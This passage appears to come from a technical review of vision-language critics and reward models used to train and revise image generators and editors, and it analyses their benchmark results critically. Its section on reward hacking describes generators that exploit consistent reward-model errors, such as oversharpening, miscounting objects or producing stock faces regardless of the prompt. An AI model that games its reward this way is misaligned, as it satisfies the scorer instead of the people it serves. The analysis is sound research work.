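For written answers, Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The model being trained writes K answers to a question about an image, and LLaVA-Critic compares every pair in both orders. With five answers, that makes 20 comparisons. If a_ij is the score of answer j relative to answer i, the total for answer i is

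r_i = Σ a_ki − Σ a_il,

where the first sum covers its scores relative to the other answers and the second covers their scores relative to it. If an answer scores 1.2 and 1.3 relative to two others, and they score 0.8 and 0.7 relative to it, its total is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a training pair. After each round, the improved model writes new answers and the process repeats.

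Xiong and colleagues report that this worked better than the reward model from the earlier LLaVA-RLHF project, even though that model was trained on human feedback. But most of LLaVA-Critic's training judgments came from GPT models, and many visual chat benchmarks use GPT models as judges. A gain on such a benchmark may partly reflect the answering model learning to produce answers that GPT models rate highly. The training pairs contain none of the critic's reasons, so the result is evidence only about its verdicts.

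### Pleasing the reward model instead of people

A generator in training will exploit any mistake its reward model makes consistently, a problem called reward hacking. For example, if the reward model overrates sharp images, the generator can keep raising its score by sharpening everything, even after people stop liking the results.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image with MultiReward, the reward kept rising while the images visibly deteriorated, and the style score on UniGenBench++ fell from 94.7 to 83.8. With RationalRewards, the reward on held-out prompts and the benchmark scores rose together. They argue that a critic can't easily inflate scores when it has to write a justification for each one first.

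But the justification can be false too. If RationalRewards consistently miscounted three mugs as four, the generator could learn to draw three when asked for four, and the critique would still say that the number was right. Scalar rewards don't always lead to obvious hacking either. Training with EditReward, a scalar model for edits, raised the GEdit-Bench scores of both image editors tested, although by less than training with RationalRewards. To find out whether critiques help, someone would have to train the same reward model with and without them and have people judge the resulting images.

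Su and colleagues' examples suggest that a scalar model can avoid some reward hacking too. After training with HPSv3, their generator tended to produce conventionally attractive, photorealistic faces whatever the prompt. When asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a realistic portrait on black. Training with CrossPairs, a scalar model that writes no critiques, led to crisp, attractive images that followed prompts better. The researchers selected these images, so the examples don't show how often either behaviour occurs.

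*RewardDance* measures reward hacking by how much the rewards vary late in training. Low variance suggests that the generator makes nearly the same high-scoring image every time. The variance soon almost disappeared with reward models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, but stayed high with 26 billion. At 2 billion parameters, it was also higher when the reward was the probability of "yes" than when it came from a regression head.

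Reward variance is an indirect measure, because two very different images can have "yes" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 and so hardly differ in reward. The variance could also shrink because all the images have become good. People gave higher ratings when the reward model was larger, which is better evidence that the generators improved. Neither result is evidence that critiques help, since RewardDance gave its scores before any reasons.

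### Revising the prompt

RationalRewards can also improve an image without training the generator. Its critique leads to a revised prompt, and the generator tries once more. Wang and colleagues call this the generate-critique-refine loop. For an image edit, it could go like this:

1. A user supplies a photograph of four red mugs and writes "make the left mug blue". The editor turns the mug blue but also repaints the wall.
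2. RationalRewards receives the instruction, the original and the edit. It restates what the user wants, then gives the edit 2.8 for following the instruction, 2.2 for preserving the original and 3.6 for visual quality, with a justification for each. The score for lettering doesn't apply.
3. In the same output, it explains that the instruction didn't specify what should stay the same, and writes a new one: "Change only the leftmost mug to blue. Keep the other three mugs red, and leave the shelf, wall and lighting unchanged."
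4. Two scores are below the threshold of 3.0, so the editor tries again with the new instruction. If every score had been 3.0 or higher, the user would have received the first edit.

The loop stops after one revision and doesn't compare the second image with the first, so a worse image can replace a better one. The result also depends on how accurately the critic reads the image. If RationalRewards doesn't detect the repainted wall, the first edit passes. If it wrongly classifies a mug as missing, the new instruction may make the editor add a fifth.

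Wang and colleagues compared revision with reinforcement learning on two image editors. ImgEdit-Bench and GEdit-Bench test general editing, and PICA-Bench tests whether edits respect physics, for example in reflections. All three have VLMs assess the results:

| Editor and test | Unchanged | RL with EditReward | RL with RationalRewards | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit-Bench | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
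| FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit-Bench | 6.51 | 6.88 | 7.37 | 7.23 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, PICA-Bench | 41.1 | – | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit-Bench | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit-Bench | 7.56 | 7.77 | 8.29 | 8.33 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, PICA-Bench | 49.7 | – | 54.1 | 55.7 |

### Can a better prompt replace training?

In these figures, revising prompts beats reinforcement learning in five of six comparisons, though the two are nearly tied on the general tests of Qwen-Image-Edit. But the paper contradicts itself about what the last column measures. Its abstract presents revision as an alternative to training, while its discussion of ImgEdit-Bench says revision was applied to editors already trained with reinforcement learning. If that were true of the whole column, the results couldn't show that revision matches training, and revision would have made FLUX.1 Kontext worse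 on GEdit-Bench.

The detailed scores are more consistent with revising the prompts alone, without training the editor. On GEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 7.37 for image quality when unchanged, 8.24 after reinforcement learning and 7.61 with revised prompts. The last score is close to the first, as one would expect if the editor hadn't been trained.

If that reading is right, the advantage of prompt revision over reinforcement learning on ImgEdit-Bench comes from only two kinds of edit for FLUX.1 Kontext. On removing objects, the unchanged editor scored 2.94, compared with 2.92 after reinforcement learning and 3.84 with revised prompts. On extracting objects, the scores were 2.15, 2.68 and 3.37, in the same order. Across the other seven kinds of edit, reinforcement learning averaged slightly higher than prompt revision, at 4.11 compared with 4.02.

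Wang and colleagues suggest that generators have abilities that poor prompts don't bring out. That could explain the results for removal, where a short instruction leaves out a lot of detail. But a clearer prompt won't help with something the generator can't do reliably, such as drawing four mugs.

Some of the gain from revision doesn't require looking at the generated image. On PICA-Bench, a separate tool that rewrites prompts before anything is generated raised FLUX.1 Kontext from 41.1 to 45.3, more than half of the improvement from revision. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the tool added only 1.3 points, compared with 5.9 from revision, so the critique seems to have mattered more there. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different models to write the prompts. A simpler check would be to generate a second image from the original prompt and let RationalRewards pick the better of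 the two.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning in this comparison was also limited. They restricted the updates with LoRA, and the training prompts may not have covered the kinds of edits in the tests. The result therefore shows only that revision can match one modest training run.

Revision takes little compute up front, but it uses more with every image. The paper's text gives about 384 GPU-hours per generator for reinforcement learning, while a table gives 16. If each critique occupies one GPU for 0.4 seconds, critiques alone would use 384 GPU-hours after about 3.5 million images, or 16 after 144,000. Regenerating images adds to that.

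### Does learning to judge improve a model's own answers?

A VLM that critiques written answers can also answer questions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on 40,000 comparisons of other models' answers. This made the model better at answering questions, although the training never rewarded it for its own answers. Its score rose from 67.8% to 74.0% on MathVista (mathematics with images), from 50.6% to 55.2% on MMMU (university-level questions), and from 46.9% to 54.7% on Video-MMMU (questions about videos).

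The developers report an average gain of 5.7% over the base model. This is a relative figure, from an average of 54.28 to one of 57.38, or 3.1 points. Those averages include two benchmarks that test judging, which is what the critic was trained for. The table leaves them out and averages the 21 answering benchmarks scored in percent, without the two that test operating a computer:

| Model | Rewarded for | Answering (21 benchmarks) | Judging (VL-RewardBench) |
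|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | – | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | – | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | Judging | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Answering | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | Answering | 58.1% | 46.1% |
| Vision-R1-7B | Answering | 56.4% | 29.3% |
| MM-Eureka-7B | Answering | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1+ | Answering, then judging | 60.2% | 59.8% |

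Little of the 3.2-point gain on answering comes from the reasoning format, since asking the base model to reason first adds only 0.3 points. But ThinkLite-VL-7B, trained from the same base model to answer questions, did slightly better. Training a model to judge may therefore have no special effect, and any reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reasoning to a checkable result might improve its answers by a similar amount.

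Such training doesn't always work, and Vision-R1 and MM-Eureka barely improved with it. But their data and methods differ from LLaVA-Critic-R1's in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether training a model to judge works better than training it to answer. Critic training raised the score of ThinkLite-VL-7B, which had already learned to reason, by about one point. That gain could come from learning to judge or just from more training on new images.

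A fairer test would train two models on the same images and questions, rewarding one for its verdicts and the other for its answers. That is difficult with this data because many of the questions call for descriptions or open-ended conversation and have no single right answer to check. Reinforcement learning can still use those questions to train a model's verdicts, given labels showing which of two answers is better.
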